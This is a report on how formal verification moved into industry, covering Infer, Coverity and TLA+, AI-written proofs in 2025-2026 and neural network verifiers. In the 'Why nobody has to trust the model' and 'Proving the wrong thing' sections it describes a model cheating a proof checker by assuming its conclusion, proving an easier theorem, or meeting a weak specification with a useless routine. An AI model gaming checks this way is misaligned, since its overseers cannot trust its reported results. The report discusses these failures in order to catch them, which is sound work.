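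CodeQL uses a different technology and could not read SDV's rules, so Microsoft had to start porting rules to it. Microsoft's *CodeQL and the Static Tools Logo Test* extends the requirement to drivers for both client and server versions of Windows, and a driver fails if it has a single "Must-Fix" defect. One of the developers who replied to the announcement expected that people would rarely run CodeQL because it runs separately from the normal build.

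### Infer and the timing of a report

Facebook's programmers made thousands of changes a day to tens of millions of lines of mobile and server code, so an analyser had to be fast. In 2013 the company bought Monoidics, a startup that grew out of academic research on separation logic, a way of reasoning about a program's memory piece by piece. That research led to the analyser Infer.

Infer's analysis is compositional, meaning it works out the result for a whole program from results for its parts. For each procedure (a named block of code that other code can call), it computes a summary of what the procedure needs and what it may return. When it reaches a call to that procedure, it uses the summary instead of analyzing the procedure again.

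A bug that Infer found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, shows why this helps. One procedure adjusts a date and sometimes returns null, meaning no value. Another procedure called it and used the result without checking for null, which could crash the program. The null came from several calls further down, and Infer's full explanation has 61 steps, but Infer could find the error from the summary alone. Summaries also save time when somebody edits the code, because Infer doesn't have to reanalyse procedures the edit doesn't affect. Checking a change typically took 15 to 20 minutes, while checking a whole app could take more than an hour.

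*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) compares two ways the Infer team delivered the tool's reports. At first the team ran Infer every night on the whole Android codebase, looked through the results and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues reported this way, although the analysis and the false alarm rate were the same.

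Facebook's developers were less surprised than the team. A developer who gets a report about old code has to put aside one problem and recall another, and may never have worked on that code. During a review, the developer who wrote the code already has it in mind and expects criticism.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The overnight figure rests on about two dozen reports, and the two sets contained different bugs. In a review, Infer normally reports only problems that the change introduces, whereas the nightly list included older ones, some of which may never have caused harm. The fix rate also counts any edit that makes a report disappear, so it would include edits that only silence a false alarm. Still, the gap is so wide that timing probably explains much of it. When Facebook released Infer's source code in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at around 80%.

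Infer's users also changed what its developers were building. In 2016 the team began work on proving that programs have no data races, errors in which two threads of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Ten months later, about a year before the team had planned to launch anything, engineers who were about to split the Android app's News Feed into several threads asked for help. The team gave up on proof and built RacerD, a fast analyser that reports likely races. Schot and Geels would call this change of goal second-order learning. Developers made over 2,500 fixes with RacerD in the year to March 2018. They acted on only about half of its reports, but told the team they valued the reports because races are hard to debug.

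### False alarms at Coverity

Coverity, which went into business in 2002 with a bug-finding tool from university research, learned about false alarms from its customers. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) reported that when more than about 30% of the tool's reports were false, customers ignored the tool and missed the real bugs it had found. They also began to dismiss complicated bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. Coverity aimed to keep the share of false reports below 20%.

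If the first few reports were wrong, customers were likely to dismiss the whole product. Programmers could also reject a correct report if they did not understand the explanation and concluded that the tool had made a mistake. More sophisticated analysis made this problem worse, because programmers had to work through the same analysis themselves to see that a report was right.

Unlike Astrée, the Coverity tool missed some errors, according to AcaWiki's summary of *A few billion lines of code later*. Coverity accepted this in return for fewer false alarms, whereas a sound analyser such as Astrée has to report every possible error it can't rule out.

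*Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam et al., 2026) describes running several analysers on C++ code at the defence company BAE Systems. The analysers produced over 160,000 detections, the vast majority from IKOS, which uses abstract interpretation as Astrée does. About 40,000 were in library code that the engineers had not written. At a minute each, reading all the detections would take one person more than a year of full-time work. But Infer, one of the tools that reported less, gave no warnings on a short test file with several known bugs, while IKOS gave 17 on the same file.

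False alarms also pile up. Andy Chou, one of Coverity's founders, pointed out in 2005 that developers fix the real defects and tend to leave the code that triggers false alarms unchanged (recounted in Reid, 2020, *False positives over time*). Suppose a tool reports 100 problems, of which 20 are false, and the developers fix the 80 real ones. The next version of the program adds ten reports, two of them false. The list now has 30 entries, and 22 of them, or 73%, are false, although the tool is as accurate as before. A tool can avoid this by showing only new reports, as Infer does during code review.

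### TLA+ at Amazon

Analysers like Infer and Coverity look for mistakes in code. Some of the worst failures of large online services come from the design, and can happen even when every line of code is what its author intended. For example, a client might ask a payment service to add £10 to an account. The server adds the money but crashes before it confirms. The client receives no reply, so it repeats the request, and the account ends up with £10 too much.

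TLA+, a language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, lets engineers describe such a design before writing the code. The description lists what can vary (the balance, the messages in transit, whether the server is running) and what can happen next (a request, a crash, a restart, a repeated request). The engineer adds a condition that must always hold, such as that the balance never exceeds the sum of the distinct payments. A program called a model checker then tries the steps in every possible order and prints a sequence that breaks the condition, if there is one. It checks a small version of the system, perhaps with three servers, so finding no violation is strong evidence, but not proof, that larger versions also meet the condition.

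Engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud computing business, have used TLA+ since 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, reported that engineers at every level of seniority had learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their evenings and weekends. By then they had applied it to ten large systems, including these:

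| System | What engineers modelled | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Moving data between machines in the background | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Copying data and tracking which servers belong to a group | Three bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Managing disk volumes | Three bugs |
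| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing the set of servers | One bug, and confirmation that a bold optimisation was safe |

One of the DynamoDB bugs could have lost customers' data. It appeared only after a particular sequence of 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. The S3 result in the second row may be better evidence about everyday engineering, because experienced people were fixing a known bug and their first fix was also wrong.

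The engineers who promoted TLA+ inside Amazon avoided the word "verification". They called their talk "Debugging Designs" and described a specification as pseudo-code that a machine can test exhaustively. In Rogers's terms, they were presenting TLA+ as compatible with existing practice, because programmers already debug and write pseudo-code.

A correct TLA+ design does not guarantee that the code follows it, and Newcombe and colleagues admitted that they had no way of knowing whether their code did. They also couldn't use TLA+ to predict gradual slowdowns under heavy load. Their evidence comes from enthusiasts describing their own successes, with no comparison with teams that designed similar systems without TLA+. But colleagues can easily verify a bug with a 35-step trace, and it's hard to argue that the team would have found it anyway when three other kinds of checking had already missed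 it.

Amazon has since added other methods. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai describe P, a language in which engineers model a system as state machines that send each other messages, which is closer to how Amazon's programmers already think about their services.

### Why most engineers never adopted formal methods

Surveys have found similar barriers to formal methods for about thirty years. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, questioned 216 professionals in Europe and North America. Respondents thought the methods were useful and intended to use them more, but considered them hard to use. The main difficulties were applying them to large systems and a lack of skills and education. These results agreed closely with those of a 1993 survey by Austin and Parkin, which had 111 responses.

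Another survey, in 2020, asked 130 formal methods experts about barriers to adoption. Li and colleagues list the top ones as engineers' lack of training, academic tools that nobody maintains professionally, poor integration into industrial design, and a steep learning curve. B and Astrée avoided the maintenance problem because companies sell and maintain them.

Interviews give more detail on what using the tools is like. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people who prove that code meets its specification, and analysed 29 of the conversations. The most common complaints were these:

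| Barrier | Interviewees who raised it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| The work requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated tools are slow | 16 |
| It is hard to communicate with people who don't know verification | 15 |
| Tools are immature | 13 |
| The learning curve is steep | 12 |
| Proofs need maintenance when the code changes | 12 |

Ten interviewees also mentioned the balance of costs and benefits, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Earlier work had paid less attention to maintenance. One interviewee complained that after a slight change to a definition, "you have random proofs breaking CI", the automatic checks that run on every code change. This barrier would matter less on a metro line, whose software may stay the same for years, than at Facebook. Eight interviewees hoped that AI would write specifications and proofs, and the cost of proof has fallen since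 2025.

These samples leave out most of the people whose behaviour they are meant to explain. Of the 30 interviewees, 17 developed tools they used, and 14 were students. The interviewees can describe what makes verification hard for those who persist, but an engineer who gave up on a prover after an afternoon would not have qualified for the study.

Li and colleagues at BAE Systems asked engineers of that kind while looking for tools that ordinary developers could add to their existing work, as part of a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The engineers, who maintained the electronic warfare software, were proficient in C++, had no training in formal methods, and made it clear that they did not want to learn a new annotation language. When the researchers tried annotation anyway, they had to write seven lines of it to verify a five-line function that adds up the numbers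 from 0 to 9. Some of that annotation was needed only so that the prover could show that the loop would end.

Most of the code also had no specification to prove it against. The project's requirements described the whole system, and the team had no documented requirements for individual functions from which to write one. The engineers were mainly interested in analysers that run on the code as it is. This is one team's experience, but Airbus had reported the same lack of specifications to Astrée's developers more than twenty years earlier.

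Amazon's engineers learned a new language, and apparently some spent weekends on it. But they had to describe only the part of a design that worried them, and could leave existing code alone. The model checker could also find a bug in the first few weeks, an immediate benefit that preventive innovations usually lack.

### Verdict

TLA+ is the hardest tool to classify as routine or not. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* describes formal methods as "routinely applied" to the design of complex software at Amazon. But slides by Schwiderski-Grosche (2023) and a colleague at the company report only dozens of projects in more than ten years, which suggests that a team has to decide to use TLA+ each time. Coverity is also hard to classify, because sales don't show whether customers act on its reports.

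| Tool | Engineers who did not build it run it | It runs by default | Its result can change a decision | Someone pays for upkeep | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification at Intel | Yes, on product teams | Yes, for the Core i7's execution cluster | Yes, engineers correct the design before manufacture | Yes, Intel | Crossed |
| Static Driver Verifier | Yes, at Microsoft and hardware makers | Formerly; not for new versions of Windows | Yes, an error could cost a driver its certificate | No longer | Crossed by 2009, now only partly |
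| Infer at Facebook | Yes | Yes, on every code change | Yes, developers rewrite the change | Yes, Facebook | Crossed |
| Coverity | Yes, its customers | Varies by customer | Only if the customer trusts the reports | Yes, through licence fees | Partly crossed |
| TLA+ at Amazon | Yes | No, teams choose it | Yes, engineers change the design | Yes, Amazon pays for engineers' time and has joined the TLA+ Foundation | Partly crossed |
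| Annotation-based provers at BAE Systems | No, only the research team tried them | No | No | No | Stalled |

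## Proofs of software written by AI, 2025 and 2026

Formal proof used to be expensive mainly because it took years of experts' time. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. By 2009 its developers had a machine-checked proof that the code matches its specification for every input. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof has 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. The proofs for CompCert, a compiler later qualified for ATR's aircraft, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

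Language models took over much of the work of writing software proofs in 2025 and 2026. At first they needed close supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, reports that the agent completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert as "project manager". In July 2025 Category, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks on a handwritten proof that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. The team later guessed, in *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, that agents could by then do more than 95% of that proof, but it did not repeat the work to check.

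In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Eleven months later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that this had already happened.

### Why nobody has to trust the model

Most of these proofs use Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), two languages for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. A language model writes a proof, and if the kernel rejects it, the model reads the error message and tries again.

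Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The model correctly writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, but then gives their sum as 2mn. The kernel rejects this step because it doesn't follow from the rules of arithmetic. On its next attempt the model writes 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number, and the kernel accepts the proof. An accepted proof is equally valid whether the model reasoned its way to it or guessed luckily after hundreds of attempts, and a hallucinated proof does no harm beyond wasting some computing time. For these reasons Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof-writing one of the best applications for language models.

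A model can still cheat in ways that the kernel alone won't catch, by assuming what it is supposed to prove or by proving an easier theorem under the same name. Developers therefore list the assumptions behind a proof and compare its theorem with a trusted copy. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes both checks on a proof that Claude wrote in Lean. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a program called a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

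Mathematicians had expected the formalisation to take years. Claude took 11 days and produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words). So proof still costs money, but more of the money goes on computing and less on experts' salaries.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Most software comes with no precise statement of what it should do, unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. Airbus and BAE Systems both had this problem. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, worked around it by starting from existing tests.

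Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to some part of the library. A fuzzer can try only as many inputs as it has time for. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs that cover all inputs up to a certain size.

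For each entry point, the theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and expects always to hold.) EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the method:

1. The team compiled each test together with its library for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions.
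2. A mathematical model defined how these programs run, including how Linux behaves and how much memory is available.
3. The team restated the expected outcome of the fuzz test as a property of the compiled program.
4. Claude wrote a proof of that property in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

The proof is about the compiled code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Airbus had to analyse its compiler's output to remove the same dependence.

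The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Keles puts the proof at a billion lines of Rocq, but Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both put it at 180 million. OpenNET adds that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction, and a line of C usually becomes several instructions. Claude's proofs are therefore longer, relative to the program, than the ones people wrote for seL4, but they took less labour.

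The size of that saving is uncertain. The announcement has fifteen authors, so a month of full-time work by all of them would be little more than one person-year, compared with twenty for seL4. But this leaves out any earlier work on the tools, and the seL4 team proved something much stronger, since a program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. The fifteen also include people with long experience of verification, such as Dino Distefano, a co-founder of the startup that brought Infer to Facebook.

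Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One bug, in the XML parser libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. As in the train-door example, a failed proof can help locate the mistake in the program.

The guarantee is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. It covers only what the fuzz tests call in single-threaded programs, and it applies to a version of the software that hardly anyone runs. The team linked the libraries against musl, a small C standard library. Anthropic acknowledged, in a remark quoted by Leip (2026) in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, that most people use them with glibc, a larger C standard library, on x86 or ARM processors.

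Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 are trying to close that gap. Programs on the more common system, x86 with glibc, are harder to reason about, even when they only compare two pieces of text. The musl routine for this has 14 instructions on RISC-V, four of them jumps, while the glibc routine for the processor Zellic chose has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Zellic and V12 started in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a proof covering a complete run of one x86 program with glibc. The proof assumes one particular model of processor, among other things, and the theorem allows the program to crash during startup.

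### Signal's encryption, down to machine code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind tried to prove a harder kind of property. The messaging app Signal relies on a protocol, a set of rules for how two phones agree on secret keys and keep changing them. Proofs about such protocols usually cover an idealised description, so a mistake in the code can still make a sound protocol insecure. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proofs that connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. That code is `libsignal`, compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set found in most phones.

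They proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two people agree on when they start a conversation.
- Authentication: each of them is really communicating with the other, and not with an impostor.
- Forward secrecy: a thief who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

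Some of the proofs are symbolic and others are computational. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so only someone with the right key can read an encrypted message, and shows that no sequence of messages gives the attacker that key. A computational proof is closer to reality. It models the attacker as a program with limited time and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers assume is too hard to solve in that time.

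A mistake would have mattered most in the specifications, which an AI agent drafted in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.

The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. DeepMind's announcement on the same day, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million lines", perhaps because it counts only some of the files. Neither number measures how much the team proved, since line counts can include leftovers from failed attempts. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, these made up about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines.

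The 26,000 lines that Chaudhuri and colleagues ask readers to trust are a more informative figure. They contain the specifications and describe what each AArch64 instruction does. There is one such line for every 250 lines of proof, so a reviewer has much less to read, though the lines would still fill about 500 printed pages.

The team proved these properties for a small test program that handles one-to-one sessions and messages, not for the whole of `libsignal`, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proofs do not cover group chats or the app's user interface. They also do not rule out someone picking up an unlocked phone and reading the messages.

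### Proving the wrong thing

The kernel checks that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the theorem is the one the user wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a sorting routine and a proof that the output is always in order. The AI could return a useless routine that always outputs an empty list, and the proof would still be valid because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

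The programmer can strengthen the specification, but it takes several attempts to get it right:

| The specification requires | A routine that satisfies it | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output in order | Return an empty list | (nothing) |
| Output in order and as long as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, using only values from the input | Repeat the first value | 3, 3, 3 |
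| Output in order, with each value as often as in the input | Sort the list | 1, 2, 3 |

Only the last version requires the routine to sort. It still doesn't limit how long the routine may take or set the order of tied items. A hospital that sorts patients by urgency might therefore find that two equally urgent patients have swapped places in the queue.

The no-crash property has a similar weakness, because a parser that ignores the file and exits normally also satisfies it. This isn't a problem for a library that people already use and that Claude left unchanged. But when Claude fixes a bug to complete a proof, someone has to check that the fix didn't remove a feature.

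Mistakes of this kind are common in practice. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. These errors occurred even though the author of a mathematics paper has usually written the intended statement in plain words a few pages earlier.

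*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects more examples. Tolmach and Klaus work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in the view that experts are still necessary, but their evidence comes mostly from other people's benchmarks. In one test, researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were well-formed Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

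An AI may also prove things about a program other than the one in use. Researchers asked Claude to describe the database Etcd in TLA+, the design language that Amazon's engineers use. It produced roughly what was in the appendix of the paper on Raft, the algorithm that Etcd implements. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the actual program.

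Engineers have several ways to catch these errors. They can prove properties of the compiled program directly, as Anthropic and DeepMind did, so that no AI has to paraphrase the source code. They can compare the outputs of the model and the real program on the same inputs. They can also put an old bug back into the program and check whether the proof now fails, which tests whether the specification is strong enough to exclude that bug. Chaudhuri and colleagues applied this idea to historical bugs. None of these methods can show that a specification is complete, because that depends on what people want from the program.

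### An objection from 1979

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, looked for mistakes and used the result in their own work, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this. In their example, a programmer feeds a 300-line program to a verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They saw little reason for the programmer to be more confident as a result.

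Their guess about length was reasonable. It comes to 67 lines of proof per line of program, compared with 23 for seL4. They were also right that nobody would read the results. No human has read Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, which has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

But the conclusion they drew from this looks weaker now. Readers are slow at finding errors in long proofs. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap only after two months of intensive checking. A kernel checks every line the same way, and it is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly. If they still don't trust it, they can run a second checker written by somebody else, and six checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

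Mathematicians also read proofs to learn why a theorem is true, and a proof checker's kernel cannot help them with that, so Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace one that people can understand. Losing that understanding matters less for software, since few engineers need to know why a parser never crashes. But engineers who leave the specification to an AI may never have to think the design through, as the seL4 team did when it spent years deciding exactly what its operating system kernel should do.

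Another objection from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis has lasted better. They pointed out that the specification of a real operating system or compiler fills volumes, and that nobody believes it is complete. Keles makes much the same point about the proofs of 2026. He can confirm a bug by looking at the report, but to check a claim that a system is verified, he has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can undermine the result. Other researchers did this for CompCert and seL4 over many years, as they reviewed the papers, built further systems on top, and found bugs despite the proofs. This is very close to the social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis considered impossible for programs in their 1979 paper.

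Keles worries that there are now far too many proofs for such treatment. He guesses that AI has multiplied the volume of software by ten and the volume of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand. These figures are impressions, not measurements, but the direction is surely right. He wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust. He also thinks that some software will never have a complete specification. A database, like a car's engine, has a precise job, but a user interface, like the car's seat, has to feel right to the person using it.

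His advice would take little effort to follow, and the Anthropic and DeepMind announcements already list limitations. His argument is less persuasive as a reason to prefer testing, because a passing test leaves open the same questions about what its author forgot to check and covers far fewer inputs than a proof.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Anthropic and Google can pay for verification out of their research budgets, and both gain publicity for their models. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, started a public programme in the same field, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

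ARIA's goal was at first political as well as technical. It wanted to demonstrate AI working under mathematical safety guarantees in areas where mistakes have serious consequences, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before it is carried out. In Smith and colleagues' terms for niches, this was an attempt to "stretch and transform" the rules under which AI companies compete.

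In the revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Ammann gives up much of that ambition because international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, by giving organisations tools they can use under existing rules. This is closer to fitting and conforming. Schot and Geels might also count it as second-order learning, since ARIA changed its assumptions about how the technology would leave the niche.

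ARIA also moved £18 million that it had set aside for fine-tuning AI models, because commercial models had improved faster than expected. The money now goes to an open-source toolkit. Part of the toolkit will store and check proofs for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel, and another part will help people write and review specifications. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, what remains to be trusted will be concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. A public funder is probably right to stop paying for something the market already provides and to spend the money on this remaining problem instead. (The programme also covers systems that contain neural networks, which raise difficulties of their own.)

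The weak point is the period after 2027. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people once the programme has ended. That will require someone to maintain the toolkit, and experts in the 2020 survey named academic tools without professional maintenance as one of the main barriers to formal methods. Companies that depend on the toolkit by then would have a reason to pay for maintenance. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the tooling money but not all the money for applications, so it has at least kept some funds for finding such companies.

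### From demonstrations to daily use

It is harder to establish whether ordinary programmers use AI-written proofs than to establish what the laboratories have achieved. Keles claims that AI-written proof is mainstream, based partly on the number of startups and on prominent developers who talk about it. Under this report's four tests, that counts as evidence of interest rather than use.

Boris Cherny leads Claude Code at Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. He asked Claude to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. They accept that the bugs were real, but add that finding bugs doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct.

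Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used the same model on the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents translated its functions into Lean one at a time, tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then proved theorems about it. A second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, which is 16% of the code that needs checking. The project produced 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

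In both projects the immediate gain was a list of bugs, just as it was for Amazon's engineers with TLA+.

Proof has advanced further in cryptography. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how its engineers write new algorithms in Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, and then verify them in Lean. Apple has published its approach to verifying corecrypto, the library used across its products. Amazon runs verified code in a service that lets companies analyse shared data without exposing individuals. According to slides from Lean (2026), that code is more than twice as fast as a common alternative on one of its main tasks.

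Cryptographic code suits proof unusually well. It is short and seldom changes, and a mistake can expose millions of people. Most importantly, a published standard often defines exactly what the code must compute, so engineers don't have to invent the specification. Amazon's code rests on about 12,000 lines of Lean and was the subject of a 2025 paper, when Category still found agents much less effective at such proofs. Cheap AI labour therefore can't fully explain the success of cryptographic proofs.

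AI-written proof of software is therefore partly in routine use. People other than the toolmakers run it, since Andrews and Zhang built neither Lean nor Claude. Its results can change decisions, because developers fix the bugs it finds. But it doesn't yet run by default. The proofs of the libraries and the Signal code were research projects, and a proof about a compiled program applies only to that exact version, so the next release needs a new one. Upkeep is therefore uncertain, because the volunteers who maintain many open-source libraries would need someone to pay for the computing each time and would have to be willing to delay a release when Claude couldn't finish the proof.

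## Verifiers for neural networks

The AI-written proofs of 2026 were about programs whose instructions somebody had chosen. A trained neural network's code is simple, mostly multiplication and addition, but its behaviour comes from numbers called parameters, which are set during training. Proving that the code multiplies correctly would not show whether the network can recognise a stop sign. Neural network verifiers therefore analyse the network together with its parameters and try to prove properties of its outputs.

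### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. It guards against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network mislabels them. Let x be an input, such as the list of brightness values in an image, and let ε be a small number. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the same label to x and to every input x′ for which

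> |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i

In an image, this lets every pixel change by up to ε, independently of the others. Local robustness doesn't require the label to be correct, so a network that labels every image a cat is locally robust everywhere.

Suppose a tiny network reads one number, x, and answers "go" or "stop". It has two neurons of the most common kind, the ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

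- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, x − 1)
- score = 1.5 + a − 2b, where a positive score means "go"

At x = 1 the score is 2.5, so the answer is "go". To check robustness for ε = 0.5, a verifier can calculate with intervals, as Astrée does for aircraft software. If x lies in [0.5, 1.5], then a lies in [0.5, 1.5] and b in [0, 0.5]. The score is at least 1.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the answer is always "go".

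The same method fails for ε = 1. In this case x lies in [0, 2], a in [0, 2] and b in [0, 1], and the lower bound on the score is 1.5 + 0 − 2 = −0.5. This bound is too low because it combines a = 0, which requires x = 0, with b = 1, which requires x = 2.

Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem at a neuron that could be either on or off:

- If x ≤ 1, then b = 0 and the score is at least 1.5.
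- If x ≥ 1, then a is at least 1 and b at most 1, so the score is at least 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5.

Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust. If either had still been negative, the verifier would have split that case again or searched it for a real counterexample.

Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on such methods. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical verifiers therefore try to avoid splitting. Reluplex, an early verifier later succeeded by Marabou, lets a neuron's output temporarily be inconsistent with its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits only at neurons that keep needing repair.

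A newer verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes tighter bounds by using straight lines instead of fixed intervals. In the example with ε = 1, a equals x and b is at most x/2. The score is therefore at least 1.5 + x − 2(x/2) = 1.5, which proves robustness without any splitting. The tool adjusts the slopes of its lines to tighten the bounds further, and when it has to split, it handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

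### Collision avoidance for drones

Reluplex became known for its use on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. They tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together took up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It uses the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

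Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover every possible input. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low is good) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days |
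| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Each proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11.1 hours |

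The counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property was false for 35 networks, which sometimes scored "clear of conflict" as the worst advice even when the other aircraft was far away. The developers then decided that this was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. In that case the specification was wrong, even though collision avoidance has much more precise requirements than most uses of neural networks.

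This was a large advance over earlier work, which had handled networks of at most 20 hidden neurons, but it was still a study of a prototype.

### The 2026 competition

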